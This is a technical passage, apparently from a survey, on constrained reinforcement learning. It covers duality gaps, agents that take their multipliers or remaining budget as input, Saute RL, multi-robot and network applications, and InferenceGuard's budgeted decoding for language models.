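The supervised theorems require each limit to be a convex function of the model's output. In a sequential task, expected future cost depends on a series of choices, and runs from different starting states can share some of those choices. Ma and colleagues assume strong duality for this case in a footnote. There appears to be no published proof that strong duality holds here in general, and a small example shows that it can fail.

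Half of all runs start at a depot and half at a junction. At the depot, a vehicle can stay, which ends the run with no reward or cost, or drive to the junction for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. At the junction, it can stop for nothing or continue for a reward and cost of 1, and the run then ends. Let p be the probability of driving at the depot and q the probability of continuing at the junction. Without discounting, the expected totals are:

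| Start | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | p(2 + q) | p(1 + q) |
| Junction | q | q |

The expected cost from each start must not exceed 0.5. The best policy continues half the time at the junction and drives a third of the time at the depot, for an average reward of 0.67.

The dual value is higher, at 0.75. With multipliers of 2 for the depot and 1 for the junction, the Lagrangian is 0.75 − pq/2, so no policy scores more than 0.75. No other multipliers give a lower maximum. Suppose one policy always drives and then stops at the junction, and another never drives but always continues. Tossing a coin before each run to choose between them meets both limits and earns 0.75, so for any multipliers, at least one of the two must score 0.75 or more. Staying and stopping have zero constraint cost, so Slater's condition holds and the gap can't be due to its failure.

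Paternain and colleagues proved strong duality for a global limit by averaging occupancy measures. Averaging those of the two policies here gives a policy with p = 1/2 and q = 1/3. Its average cost is 0.5 and its average reward is 0.75, the same as for the coin toss. But its expected cost is 0.67 from the depot and 0.33 from the junction, so it breaks the limit at the depot. Averaging preserves the average cost over all runs but not the expected cost from each start, so the limits for each start are not linear in one shared occupancy measure.

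The gap disappears if the policy knows where each run began. On runs that start at the depot, it can then drive half the time and always stop at the junction. On runs that start at the junction, it can continue half the time. This meets both limits and earns 0.75. Limits on the expected immediate cost in each visited state don't cause this problem, because they are linear in a single occupancy measure.

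*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves that a gap can also arise when the designer is unsure how likely each transition is. One policy must then work for a range of transition probabilities, much as one policy here must work for several starting states. In the paper's example, the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

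### Why prompts are easier

The prompt stays in a chatbot's context while it writes the response, so responses to different prompts never pass through the same state. An unrestricted policy can therefore still treat each prompt as a separate problem, even when it chooses one token at a time.

Even if every prompt has a finite multiplier, there may be no single bound that covers them all. In the two-prompt example, prompt A had a multiplier of 1 when its cautious answer had a cost of 0 and the limit was 0.5. If the cautious answer had a cost of 0.49, the multiplier would be 9.6, and at 0.4999 it would be 19. Multipliers can therefore be arbitrarily large in a set of prompts whose safest answers have costs closer and closer to the limit.

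A real chatbot shares network weights across prompts, and this sharing can also produce a duality gap. It can raise the multiplier on a rare prompt that is hard for the network to separate from common ones, much as sharing one speed raised the multiplier on the slowest road.

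## Why give the policy its multiplier as an input?

In the depot and junction example, one policy for every start did worse than a policy that was given each run's starting point. A policy can also lack information it needs when all the limits are on averages. Strong duality guarantees that some constant multipliers give the value of the best attainable reward, but an agent trained with those multipliers may still break the limits. One remedy is to give the policy the multipliers as input and keep adjusting them after training.

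### A robot with two rooms to watch

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a monitoring task. A robot moves between a hall and two rooms. From the hall it must enter room 1 or room 2, and from a room it can stay or return to the hall. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room, and earns a reward of 1 for every step in the hall.

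The robot must spend two-thirds of its time in the rooms, so its average reward can be at most 1/3. It earns this if it tosses a coin at every choice, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

We can write each requirement as a cost limit. Every step outside room 1 has a cost of 1, and the average of this cost must not exceed 2/3. Steps outside room 2 have a separate cost with the same limit. With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the score for a step is 1 in the hall, λ₁ in room 1 and λ₂ in room 2, minus (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 wherever the robot is. The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

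Let λ be the larger multiplier. The robot can't stay in the hall, so its main options are to alternate between the hall and the room with the larger multiplier, which scores (1 + λ)/2 per step, or to stay in that room, which scores λ. The table covers every case where λ₁ ≥ λ₂. The other cases are the same with the rooms swapped.

| Multipliers | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between the hall and room 1 | No time in room 2 |
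| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Any policy that avoids room 2 | No time in room 2 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₂ < λ₁ | Stay in room 1 | No time in room 2 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to the hall at every second step | At least one room gets a quarter of the time or less |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Settle in either room for good | Each run neglects one room |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Every policy ties | Depends on which policy training returns |

No choice of multipliers singles out the optimal policy. When the multipliers are equal and above 1, the robot could toss a coin once and stay in the room the coin selects. Averaged over many runs, it would spend half its time in each room and meet both limits. But every run would break one of the limits, and the average reward would be zero instead of 1/3.

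### The right value without the right policy

This result is consistent with strong duality. When both multipliers are 1, every step scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the best reward under the limits. Other multipliers give a higher bound, for example 0.42 when both are 0.5 and 0.67 when both are 2. Dual ascent can therefore find the right multipliers and value, but it can't find the right policy this way, because a robot that never enters room 2 also scores 1/3.

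For this reason, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues reject the inference that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning. When strong duality holds, every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the score at the best multipliers, but a policy can maximise that score without solving the constrained problem.

Such ties are common. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while a constrained one often requires randomising. A constrained solution that has to randomise must therefore tie with some policy that doesn't. The same difficulty arose in the two-speed vehicle example at λ = 4.

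If only one policy maximises the score at the best multipliers, that policy is the solution, and a fixed weight is enough. This is true of an unrestricted chatbot policy trained with a KL penalty, because the formula for π_λ gives exactly one policy for each λ. The problem mainly concerns agents trained on reward and cost alone.

### Adjusting λ while the robot works

In the first of the remedy's two phases, the robot learns a policy π(s, λ) that takes its location s and the two multipliers λ as input. It trains on many sampled values of λ, and for each one it learns to maximise the score with those weights. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a larger state, so any standard algorithm works.

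In the second phase, the network no longer changes, but the multipliers do. The robot works in epochs, each lasting a fixed number of steps. After each epoch, the multiplier for room i becomes

max(λᵢ + α(1/3 − share of the epoch spent in room i), 0),

where α is the step size. This is dual ascent, but it now runs while the robot is in use.

With α = 0.5, λ₁ rises by 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 in an epoch without visits to room 1 and falls by 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 in an epoch spent entirely there. Two epochs away cancel out one epoch there, so λ₁ has no long-run trend if the agent spends a third of its time in room 1.

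The next table follows an ideal policy through six epochs, ignoring the few steps it takes to change rooms.

| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.04 | Stays in room 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.71 | Stays in room 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Alternates between the hall and room 2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | Alternates between the hall and room 1 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | Alternates between the hall and room 2 |
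| 6 | 0.96 | 0.88 | Alternates between the hall and room 1 |

After the sixth epoch, the multipliers are back at 0.88 and 1.04 and the cycle repeats. The robot breaks at least one limit in every epoch, but over the whole cycle it spends the equivalent of two epochs in each place, which meets both limits and earns the best possible reward of 1/3. The limits hold over the cycle because the oscillating multipliers make the robot switch between policies, whereas earlier sections treated oscillation as a defect to remove.

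### The multiplier as a record of past shortfall

If λ₁ starts at zero and is never clipped at zero, it equals α times the total shortfall in room 1, measured in epochs. At α = 0.5, a multiplier of 1 means that the agent has so far spent two epochs less in room 1 than it should have. The multiplier therefore records past shortfalls. A policy whose only input is the agent's location has no record of which room is behind, so it has to randomise. Adding λ as an input lets the policy give each room its required time without randomising.

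When the robot has spent more time in a room than it must, the multiplier may reach zero, and any further surplus is lost. This keeps the robot from building up a large credit and then neglecting the room for a long time. It also means that the actual shortfall can be smaller than λ₁/α but never larger. After k epochs, the average shortfall per epoch is therefore at most

λ₁/(αk).

In the six-epoch cycle, λ₁ never exceeds about 1.04, so room 1 can be at most 3.5 percentage points short of its third of the time after 60 epochs, and at most 0.35 points short after 600. The shortfall vanishes in the long run as long as the multipliers don't keep growing in proportion to time.

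These multipliers reflect what has already happened and would be the same in the hall as in either room. The multiplier networks described earlier instead produce multipliers meant to reflect the danger of the agent's present state.

### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps every long-run average cost within its limit with probability one. The expected long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most αB²/2, where B bounds the difference between each cost and its limit.

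The theorem has four requirements:

- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- The constraint terms are bounded.
- For every λ, the policy in use maximises the score with those weights.
- The average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average cost of the policy in use.

The proof uses B as a bound on the length of the vector of all constraint terms, although the theorem describes it as a bound on each term. If B bounds only each term, the loss with m limits could be up to m times as large. In the monitoring task, the squared length of the vector is at most (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. With α = 0.5, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.14, so the robot earns at least 0.19 per step. The ideal policy in the table earned the full 0.33.

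A smaller step size improves the guarantee but slows the response. At α = 0.05, the possible loss falls to 0.014, but a multiplier of 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 20 epochs instead of two. The delay matters most at the start. While both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to the hall at every second step and each room gets only a quarter of the time. At α = 0.5, the multipliers rise during this period by an average of 0.5 × (1/3 − 1/4), or about 0.04, per epoch, so they take about 24 epochs to reach 1, compared with about 240 at α = 0.05.

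The theorem doesn't limit harm in any one step or short period. A multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit. This is acceptable for a robot that neglects a room for a while, but a vehicle with a limit on average crashes would have to crash before its multiplier rose. The long-run guarantee holds for each run separately, while a limit on expected cost only has to hold on average over runs.

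In practice, the estimates from short epochs are biased, because the result of ten steps depends on where the robot starts. A second version of the theorem allows a small bias if the epochs are long enough, but it also requires a technical condition on the dual function. Trained networks also only approximate the best policy for each λ. *Saute RL* (2022), which adds the remaining budget to the state instead of a multiplier, notes that it is unclear whether the trained policy meets the limits with probability one.

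### Four regions in a square

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method on a larger task. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 square and has to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. It has no other reward. Training took a million iterations of 20 steps each. The trained policy moved towards the region with the highest multiplier, and when two regions had high multipliers, it moved towards either one.

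In use, the multipliers changed after every time step, with a step size of 0.01. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 time steps, usually by a wide margin. Regions with stricter requirements had higher multipliers on average.

This shows that a trained network can switch between regions well enough to meet several limits at once. But the four requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, so the task left a lot of slack. Because the task had nothing else to maximise, the experiment couldn't test whether the reward came close to the optimum.

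The three-place task is a better test of that, because its limits leave no slack at the optimum. In a simulation of 1,000 ten-step epochs, λ₁ passed 1 in epoch 989 and the policy for room 1 switched from always leaving to always staying. The time in room 1 averaged exactly a third of an epoch over the whole run, though it was never exactly a third in any single epoch.

### Averaging past policies

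In theory, a designer can also recover a single policy by averaging the policies the agent used while the multipliers changed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. The designer would therefore have to store every past version.

The average must also account for how often each policy visits each state. In the six-epoch cycle, only the policy from epoch 2 stays in room 1, and the other five would leave it at once. If we simply average the action probabilities, the new policy stays in room 1 one time in six, and does the same in room 2. It then spends only 27% of its time in each room, which breaks both limits.

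Averaging occupancy measures gives the right answer. Half of the cycle's steps in room 1 come from epoch 2, when the robot stays, and half from epochs 4 and 6, when it leaves. The average policy, weighted by these visits, therefore stays half the time. This is the optimal policy, which tosses a coin at every choice. But computing these weights for a large task requires reliable estimates of how often each past policy visits each state.

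### Ordinary primal-dual training

Ordinary primal-dual training adjusts the policy and the multipliers together. It produces the same switching in the monitoring task, so a designer who stops training gets a policy that neglects a room. To meet the limits on average, the agent would have to keep learning while in use, which requires reliable gradient estimates from a policy that keeps changing.

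A policy without λ as an input also needs time to learn after each change in the multipliers. In a primal-dual simulation with 400,000 epochs, λ₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about epoch 390,000. Meanwhile, the multiplier and the shortfall kept growing. The augmented policy, which takes λ as an input, switched at once because it had already learned what to do for each value. The step size for the multipliers was 200 times smaller in the primal-dual simulation, so the difference in epochs overstates how much faster the augmented policy is.

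### Teams of robots

Later work extends the method to several agents that share constraints. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots cover each of four zones at least 30% of the time. These requirements add up to 120%, so one robot can't meet them alone. Each robot keeps its own copy of the multipliers. When the two are close enough to communicate, they share which zones each has visited.

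The robots met all four requirements in the long run, although they were within range of each other only 30% of the time. The paper's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a connected network and requires the shares to add up to at most the number of robots minus one, a limit of 100% here. The method can therefore work outside the conditions of the proof.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) allows for unreliable communication. If a message about a visit arrives too late, a robot's multipliers will be wrong, and such errors could add up. The new method therefore shrinks every multiplier slightly at each update, so old errors fade. Because this also erases part of the true shortfall, the theorem guarantees each requirement only up to a margin equal to the square root of the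 shrinkage rate times the number of zones.

In the main experiment, five robots patrolled six zones with requirements of 10%, 20% and so on up to 60%. The shrinkage rate was 1%, so the margin was √0.06, or 24 percentage points. For the strictest zone, the theorem would guarantee only about 36% of the time instead of 60%, and for the two easiest zones it would guarantee nothing. The robots still met every requirement in full in all five runs.

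Communication mattered. Robots in line of sight could always exchange messages. When walls blocked their view and they could only exchange messages within about 4 metres or less, they missed some of the requirements.

### Buildings that share a power grid

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) tests what happens when the policy doesn't receive the multiplier as an input. In the paper's simulation, buildings draw power from the grid, use batteries or postpone some of their demand. Average grid use must stay below 27% of peak demand, and each building must eventually meet all of its demand. Each of the two requirements has a multiplier.

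Of 414 sets of policies, each trained with a different fixed pair of multipliers, only seven kept grid use within the limit without postponing more and more demand. Fixed multipliers can therefore work in this task, unlike in the monitoring task, but a designer would have to search hard for them. With one of those seven pairs, two of four standard multi-agent algorithms kept grid use near the limit at about the same cost as the augmented method. The augmented method's main advantage here is that it finds suitable multipliers by itself.

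The buildings also need to coordinate, so each keeps its own copy of the grid multiplier and averages it with its neighbours' copies after every step. With this averaging, seven buildings met the grid limit in all ten runs, at a cost less than 0.1% higher than with one central multiplier. When the buildings didn't share their multipliers, they stayed within the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The method needed only one policy for each of two types of building, and training both took 27 minutes. The same two policies also ran in simulations with up to 1,000 buildings.

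The average multiplier was 1.49 with local exchange and 2.11 with central control, but grid use was almost the same, about 5% below the limit in both cases. A multiplier that had settled would be zero that far below the limit. The multipliers were therefore probably still rising and falling with demand, so their averages are a poor guide to the price of grid power.

### Mobile networks

Several studies apply the method to wireless networks, where traffic changes after training. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains one policy for all multipliers and network layouts and uses regression to estimate the multipliers. *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (2025) uses a similar policy for networks that must coexist.

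Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, report more detailed evidence. One program switches off transmitter cells to save energy, while a second program spreads traffic over the remaining cells. The limit applies to the average share of users with poor service. Only the first program sees λ, which changes according to

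λ ← λ exp(α(V − V*)/V*),

where V is the measured share of users with poor service and V* is the target. With α = 0.5 and a target of 5%, a measurement of 6% raises λ by about 11%. A measurement of 15% multiplies it by 2.7. Even perfect service lowers λ by only 39%, so the multiplier can rise faster than it can fall.

In this application, λ can settle at a fixed value. The theory assumes that service improves smoothly as λ rises, so one value of λ gives exactly the target. The monitoring task violates this assumption because the robot's behaviour changes abruptly when a multiplier passes 1. If no allowed λ reaches the target, the multiplier stays at one end of its range, and the operator can take this as a sign that the policy needs retraining.

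Ko and colleagues also address which multipliers to train on. Spreading log λ evenly over a wide range wastes many samples on values where changing λ hardly affects service. Their method, ATTUNE, instead spreads the service targets evenly and looks up the multiplier for each in a table, which it updates with the service measured during training. In simulations, this saved more energy than training on a wide fixed range.

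One ATTUNE policy saved about as much energy as three policies trained for different service limits. When traffic was light, it saved about seven percentage points more than an earlier method with a fixed policy, because it could lower λ and switch off more cells. Ko and colleagues also paired the energy program, without retraining, with traffic programs from separate training runs. In all 20 pairs, the share of users with poor service stayed within half a percentage point of the target. They had to set the target slightly below the actual limit to keep every pair within that limit.

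### Using the accumulated excess instead

If the multiplier is a record of past excess cost, the policy could also see that excess directly. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do this by adding the total excess so far, z, to the state. If a step changes the total from z to z′, the agent receives

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

The function Φ is zero when the excess z is zero or negative, curves upward until z reaches a threshold W, and is a straight line beyond it. Its slope at z acts as the penalty per unit of additional cost. This penalty rises from zero in proportion to z, then stays at a maximum Λ once z reaches W. With W = 10 and Λ = 5, the penalty is 2 at an excess of 4, and 5 at any excess above 10.

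When we add up the rewards of a run, all the Φ terms except the last cancel, leaving the ordinary total reward minus Φ at the final excess. The reward rule stays the same throughout learning, whereas each update of an ordinary multiplier changes it. The agent can also plan for how its actions will affect later values of the multiplier. In the monitoring task, by contrast, training holds λ fixed within each episode.

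For problems with finitely many states and actions, Yu, Bae and Lee prove that the total loss of reward and the total excess cost both grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. With 100 times as many steps, the bound on the average excess per step is about a tenth as large. This bound includes the cost incurred during learning, which the theorem for multiplier-augmented policies leaves out because it assumes training is complete. The algorithm requires as input how far below the limit some policy can keep the cost. Like the multiplier method, it limits only the average over a run.

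## How can a cost limit be kept on every run?

Suppose an agent can take a risk at each of two steps, and each risk has a cost of 1. The first risk gives a reward of 2. The second gives a reward of 1 or 5 with equal chance, and the agent finds out which only when it reaches the second step. The limit on total cost is 1.

If the limit applies to the average over runs, the multiplier is 2. The agent takes the second risk when its reward is 5 and declines it when its reward is 1, which adds 0.5 to the average cost. It also takes the first risk in half of all runs, which adds the remaining 0.5 that the limit allows. The average reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, but the agent takes both risks in a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs has a cost of 2.

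If the limit applies to every run, the agent can take at most one risk. Taking the first gives a reward of 2. Skipping it and taking the second, whatever its reward, gives 3 on average, which is the best average reward possible under this limit.

No fixed multiplier produces this policy. The agent declines the first risk only if λ is at least 2, but then it also declines a second risk with a reward of 1, so it earns at most 2.5. To do better, it needs to track its remaining budget, the part of the allowed cost it has not yet used. The next table gives the best average reward from each step onward.

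| Budget left | From step one | From step two, before the agent sees what it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |

At step one, the first unit of budget is worth 3 and a second unit is worth 2. If the agent has one unit and spends it at step one, its best future reward falls from 3 to 0, so the risk is worth taking only if its immediate reward is more than 3. If the agent has two units, spending one leaves its best future reward at 3, so any positive immediate reward is enough. The reward needed to justify a unit of cost therefore depends on the time step and the remaining budget.

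### Adding the budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this idea into a general method. They add the remaining budget z to what the policy sees. It starts at the limit d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

(z − c)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by γ converts the budget into the next step's units. If d is 10 and γ is 0.9, a cost of 1 leaves 9. Costs at the next step count for only 0.9 as much, so this is enough for 10 units there. The agent can therefore pay a cost of 1 at every step forever, which agrees with the discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

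The method requires costs that are never negative, so a run that exceeds the limit can't get back under it. The total cost therefore stays within the limit exactly when the remaining budget, z, never falls below zero. This means the limit on the whole run can be replaced by a check on z at every step.

The method also changes the reward. While z is zero or more, the agent receives r as usual. Once z is negative, it receives −n at every step instead, where n is a large number. (Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, so their penalty has the opposite sign.)

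The result is an ordinary decision process with no separate constraint. The next budget depends only on the present budget and the cost of the present step, so the best total reward satisfies Bellman's equation:

v(s, z) = maxₐ [r̃(s, z, a) + γᵣ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′, z′)].

Here r̃ is the changed reward, z′ is the next budget and γᵣ is the discount factor for rewards. The two discount factors can differ because the agent never adds cost to reward. The same kind of calculation produces the table for the two-step example. This calculation needs no multiplier, since the difference in v between two budgets already shows how much value the extra budget adds.

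Bellman's principle failed in Haviv's example because harm in some runs used up the budget for others. When each run has its own budget, the best way to continue depends only on the present state and how much of that run's budget is left.

In practice, a designer puts a wrapper around the simulator that tracks z and changes the reward. The learning algorithm itself stays the same.

### What a finite penalty leaves open

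If the penalty for exceeding the cost limit is infinite, any policy with a positive probability of exceeding it has an average reward of minus infinity. An optimal policy with a finite average reward therefore stays within the limit with probability one, and it has the highest average reward among policies that do so.

The theorem assumes that some policy keeps the cost within the limit on every run. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the limit, as when a slippery road can cause a crash however the car is driven, then every policy scores minus infinity and the method gives no way to choose among them.

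Learning algorithms can't work with infinite rewards, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n. They prove that as n grows, the best achievable value converges to the value under an infinite penalty. The proof requires bounded rewards and some continuity conditions.

This result is about values, and the optimal policy can still be unsafe at every finite penalty. Suppose an agent can choose its probability p of overspending, which adds √p to its reward, and each overspent run incurs a penalty of n. The agent maximises √p − np, so it chooses p = 1/(4n²), which is 1 in 400 for n = 10 and 1 in 40,000 for n = 100. Its advantage over a safe policy is 1/(4n), which shrinks to zero as n grows, but p is positive for every finite n.

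In other problems a finite penalty is enough. In the two-step example, an agent that has taken the first risk can still take a second one with a reward of 5. With a penalty of n for exceeding the cost limit, this plan has an expected reward of 2 + 0.5 × (5 − n), which is less than the 3 from waiting whenever n exceeds 3. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large n might not approximate the strict limit well in some settings.

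The guarantee also applies only to the finished policy. An agent learns about the penalty by exceeding the cost limit, so training can be unsafe. Each further limit would add another variable to the state, and Sootla and colleagues did not cover that case.

### Early results with Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and robots that had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. They trained each method five times and ran each policy 100 times in most tests. In all of these experiments they set Sauté RL's cost discount factor to 1, so late costs counted as much as early ones.

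In the first task, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of angles. PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the cost limit in every test run when combined with Sauté RL. Versions with a single multiplier exceeded it in some runs. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but 500 runs without a violation can't establish that. A policy that exceeds the limit in 0.6% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a violation.

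The next table shows costs recorded during training for a robot that had to reach a goal with a cost budget of 20. One method limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Average limit, one multiplier | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
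| Average limit, PID controller | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| CVaR limit | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté RL | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The policy with one multiplier kept its average cost below 20, although at least a tenth of its runs cost 52 or more. The average limit was easy to meet because Sootla and colleagues set it near the average cost of an agent with no limit, which left the multiplier almost nothing to correct. The comparison therefore shows that the same behaviour can meet an average limit and break a limit on every run, but it is little evidence of how well either algorithm enforces a limit.

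Sauté RL still went over the budget in a few runs of this task. Its average reward was lower than the multiplier method's because in a small number of runs the robot avoided danger but didn't reach the goal. Most Sauté RL runs got as much reward as the multiplier method's runs.

When the penalty was removed from the method, a policy for balancing a double pendulum behaved much like one with no cost limit. When the penalty was kept but the budget was removed as an input, the policy was too cautious and left part of the budget unused, because its actions couldn't depend on how much remained. The budget input mattered little in the swing-up task because every test run started from almost the same position, so the elapsed time roughly indicated how much of the budget the agent had used.

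On the double pendulum, an intermediate penalty gave the highest average reward, although in theory the penalty should be as large as possible. The average was about 72 at n = 10, 84 at n = 1,000 and 76 at n = 100,000. The largest penalties also produced more runs with unusual costs, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

Because the limit is the starting value of z, an operator can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some runs exceeded the limit. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 made the policies safer at both 40 and 80.

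### Other limits from the same record

A designer may be willing to let a few runs exceed the limit, d. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises only runs whose total cost exceeds d. Different penalties correspond to different limits.

| Penalty on a run that exceeds d | What it limits |
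|---|---|
| λ times the run's whole cost | Expected cost, if λ is large enough |
| A fixed amount | The chance of exceeding d, known as a value-at-risk limit |
| λ times the excess over d | The average excess, a CVaR-type limit |
| Infinite | The cost of every run |

Penalizing the whole cost requires keeping a running total. When the total first passes the limit, the agent receives a penalty for all of it, and afterwards it receives a penalty for each new cost as it arises. An ordinary multiplier would also penalize runs that stay within the limit.

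The penalty on the excess is the run-level version of rectified cost. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for any λ, the resulting policy earns the most reward of all policies whose average excess is below some value β. This β is at most the reward lost by making every run safe, divided by λ, so it shrinks to zero as λ grows. A small β also limits the cost of the worst runs, because the average cost of the worst fraction q of runs is at most d + β/q. With β = 0.1, the worst 5% of runs cost at most d + 2 on average.

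Jiang and colleagues prove that, for expected cost, every λ above a threshold gives a policy within the limit. The threshold is the same loss of reward divided by a margin. The margin is d minus the largest expected cost that runs within the limit can contribute. In the two-step example, an agent that waits always incurs a cost of exactly 1, so the margin is zero and the theorem gives no finite threshold, although any λ above 1.5 is enough.

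Meeting the expected limit this way can also waste reward. In the two-step example, the agent with λ above 1.5 waits and earns 3, while the best policy under the expected limit earns 3.5. Lowering λ to between 0.5 and 1.5 breaks the limit, because the agent then takes the first risk and gambles on a 5, for an expected cost of 1.5.

An example from Jiang and colleagues has the same problem. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward and cost of 3, and the expected cost must not exceed 4. The agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. They increased λ until the policy met the limit, which happened at 2.6 with an ordinary multiplier and at 1.1 with their penalty. Both methods then gave an expected reward of 4. But an agent that took the two higher-cost routes half the time would have an expected cost of 4 and an expected reward of 5.5. The smaller λ is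 not much of an advantage here because both methods miss the best policy.

In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues also used a prediction of future cost. Their main algorithm, Safe SAC, chooses only actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost is within the limit. On two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Safe SAC earned the most reward among methods that kept expected cost within the limit of 15. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit. This test can't separate the effect of the penalty from those of filtering actions and using SAC.

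### A budget for a language model's response

A language model can also have a safety budget that shrinks as it writes. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of Sauté RL to a model whose weights stay fixed. Its method, InferenceGuard, chooses among continuations that the model generates. The details and figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

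The state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, which starts at 10. A learned cost model scores the text. A response that ends with no budget left receives a large penalty, and any other response receives its score as its reward.

A cost limit is hard to keep on every run because a bad start may not use up the budget until much later. Ji and colleagues found that simply adding the budget to decoders that choose one token at a time didn't help, because the budget had no effect on the choice while any was left, and once it had run out the decoder couldn't go back and change earlier tokens.

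InferenceGuard therefore uses a critic, a separate network with about 0.7 billion parameters. The critic takes the language model's latent state, the internal numbers the model computes from the text so far, and predicts whether any budget will remain at the end of the response and what reward the response will get. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five complete responses per training prompt, all sampled from the unmodified model.

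To write a response, InferenceGuard repeats these steps:

1. The model generates 128 or more continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The critic scores them. A continuation gets its predicted reward if the critic expects some budget to remain, and the penalty otherwise.
3. If none looks safe, the model tries again, without repeating tokens it has already used at the same positions.
4. The search keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to 128 tokens in total.

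Ji and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B, which already had safety training. They compared it with best-of-N sampling and beam search, which extends several partial responses at once. Each search used either a fixed multiplier of 5 or the remaining budget. The table shows the largest search of each type with these settings.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: within budget | Beaver: reward | Beaver: within budget |
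|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 6.15 | 29% | 5.83 | 76% |
| Best-of-N, multiplier | 6.04 | 52% | 6.61 | 86% |
| Best-of-N, budget | 7.78 | 66% | 9.01 | 98% |
| Beam search, multiplier | 6.69 | 52% | 8.63 | 87% |
| Beam search, budget | 8.69 | 62% | 10.31 | 97% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91% | 10.27 | 100% |

Replacing the multiplier with a budget raised both reward and safety in all four comparisons. As with Safe RLHF, the multiplier kept rewarding lower cost in responses already within the limit, which reduced helpfulness. With Alpaca, best-of-N had a lower average cost with the multiplier (−1.27) than with the budget (0.42), but the budget kept more responses within the limit, which is another example of safety compensation.

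Unlike in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the multiplier λ was not tuned to a cost limit, so a poor choice of λ may explain part of the gap. But doubling λ to 10 raised best-of-N's share of safe Alpaca responses only from 52% to 54%.

The critic made a modest difference. Without it, InferenceGuard kept 88% of Alpaca's responses and 99.7% of Beaver's within the budget. The search is also slow, taking 71 seconds for an Alpaca response with the critic, compared with about one second for the model alone.

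### What InferenceGuard guarantees

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under an infinite penalty stays within the budget with probability one. They also prove that a policy that is optimal in terms of the latent state is optimal for the original text. Both results apply to an exact solution. InferenceGuard searches a limited number of samples with an imperfect critic, so it can still exceed the budget, as it did on 9% of Alpaca responses.

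Beaver's 100% result depends on the cost model, which was used to train the critic, guide the search and score the final responses. A search that tries hundreds of continuations may find harmful text that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, and the preprint reports no check by human judges.

Ji and colleagues say the budget only decreases, but several of their average costs are below zero, so a response can apparently regain budget. Checking the budget at every step would then reject some responses whose total cost is within the limit. The critic avoids this problem because it predicts the budget left at the end.

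### Removing actions instead of penalising them

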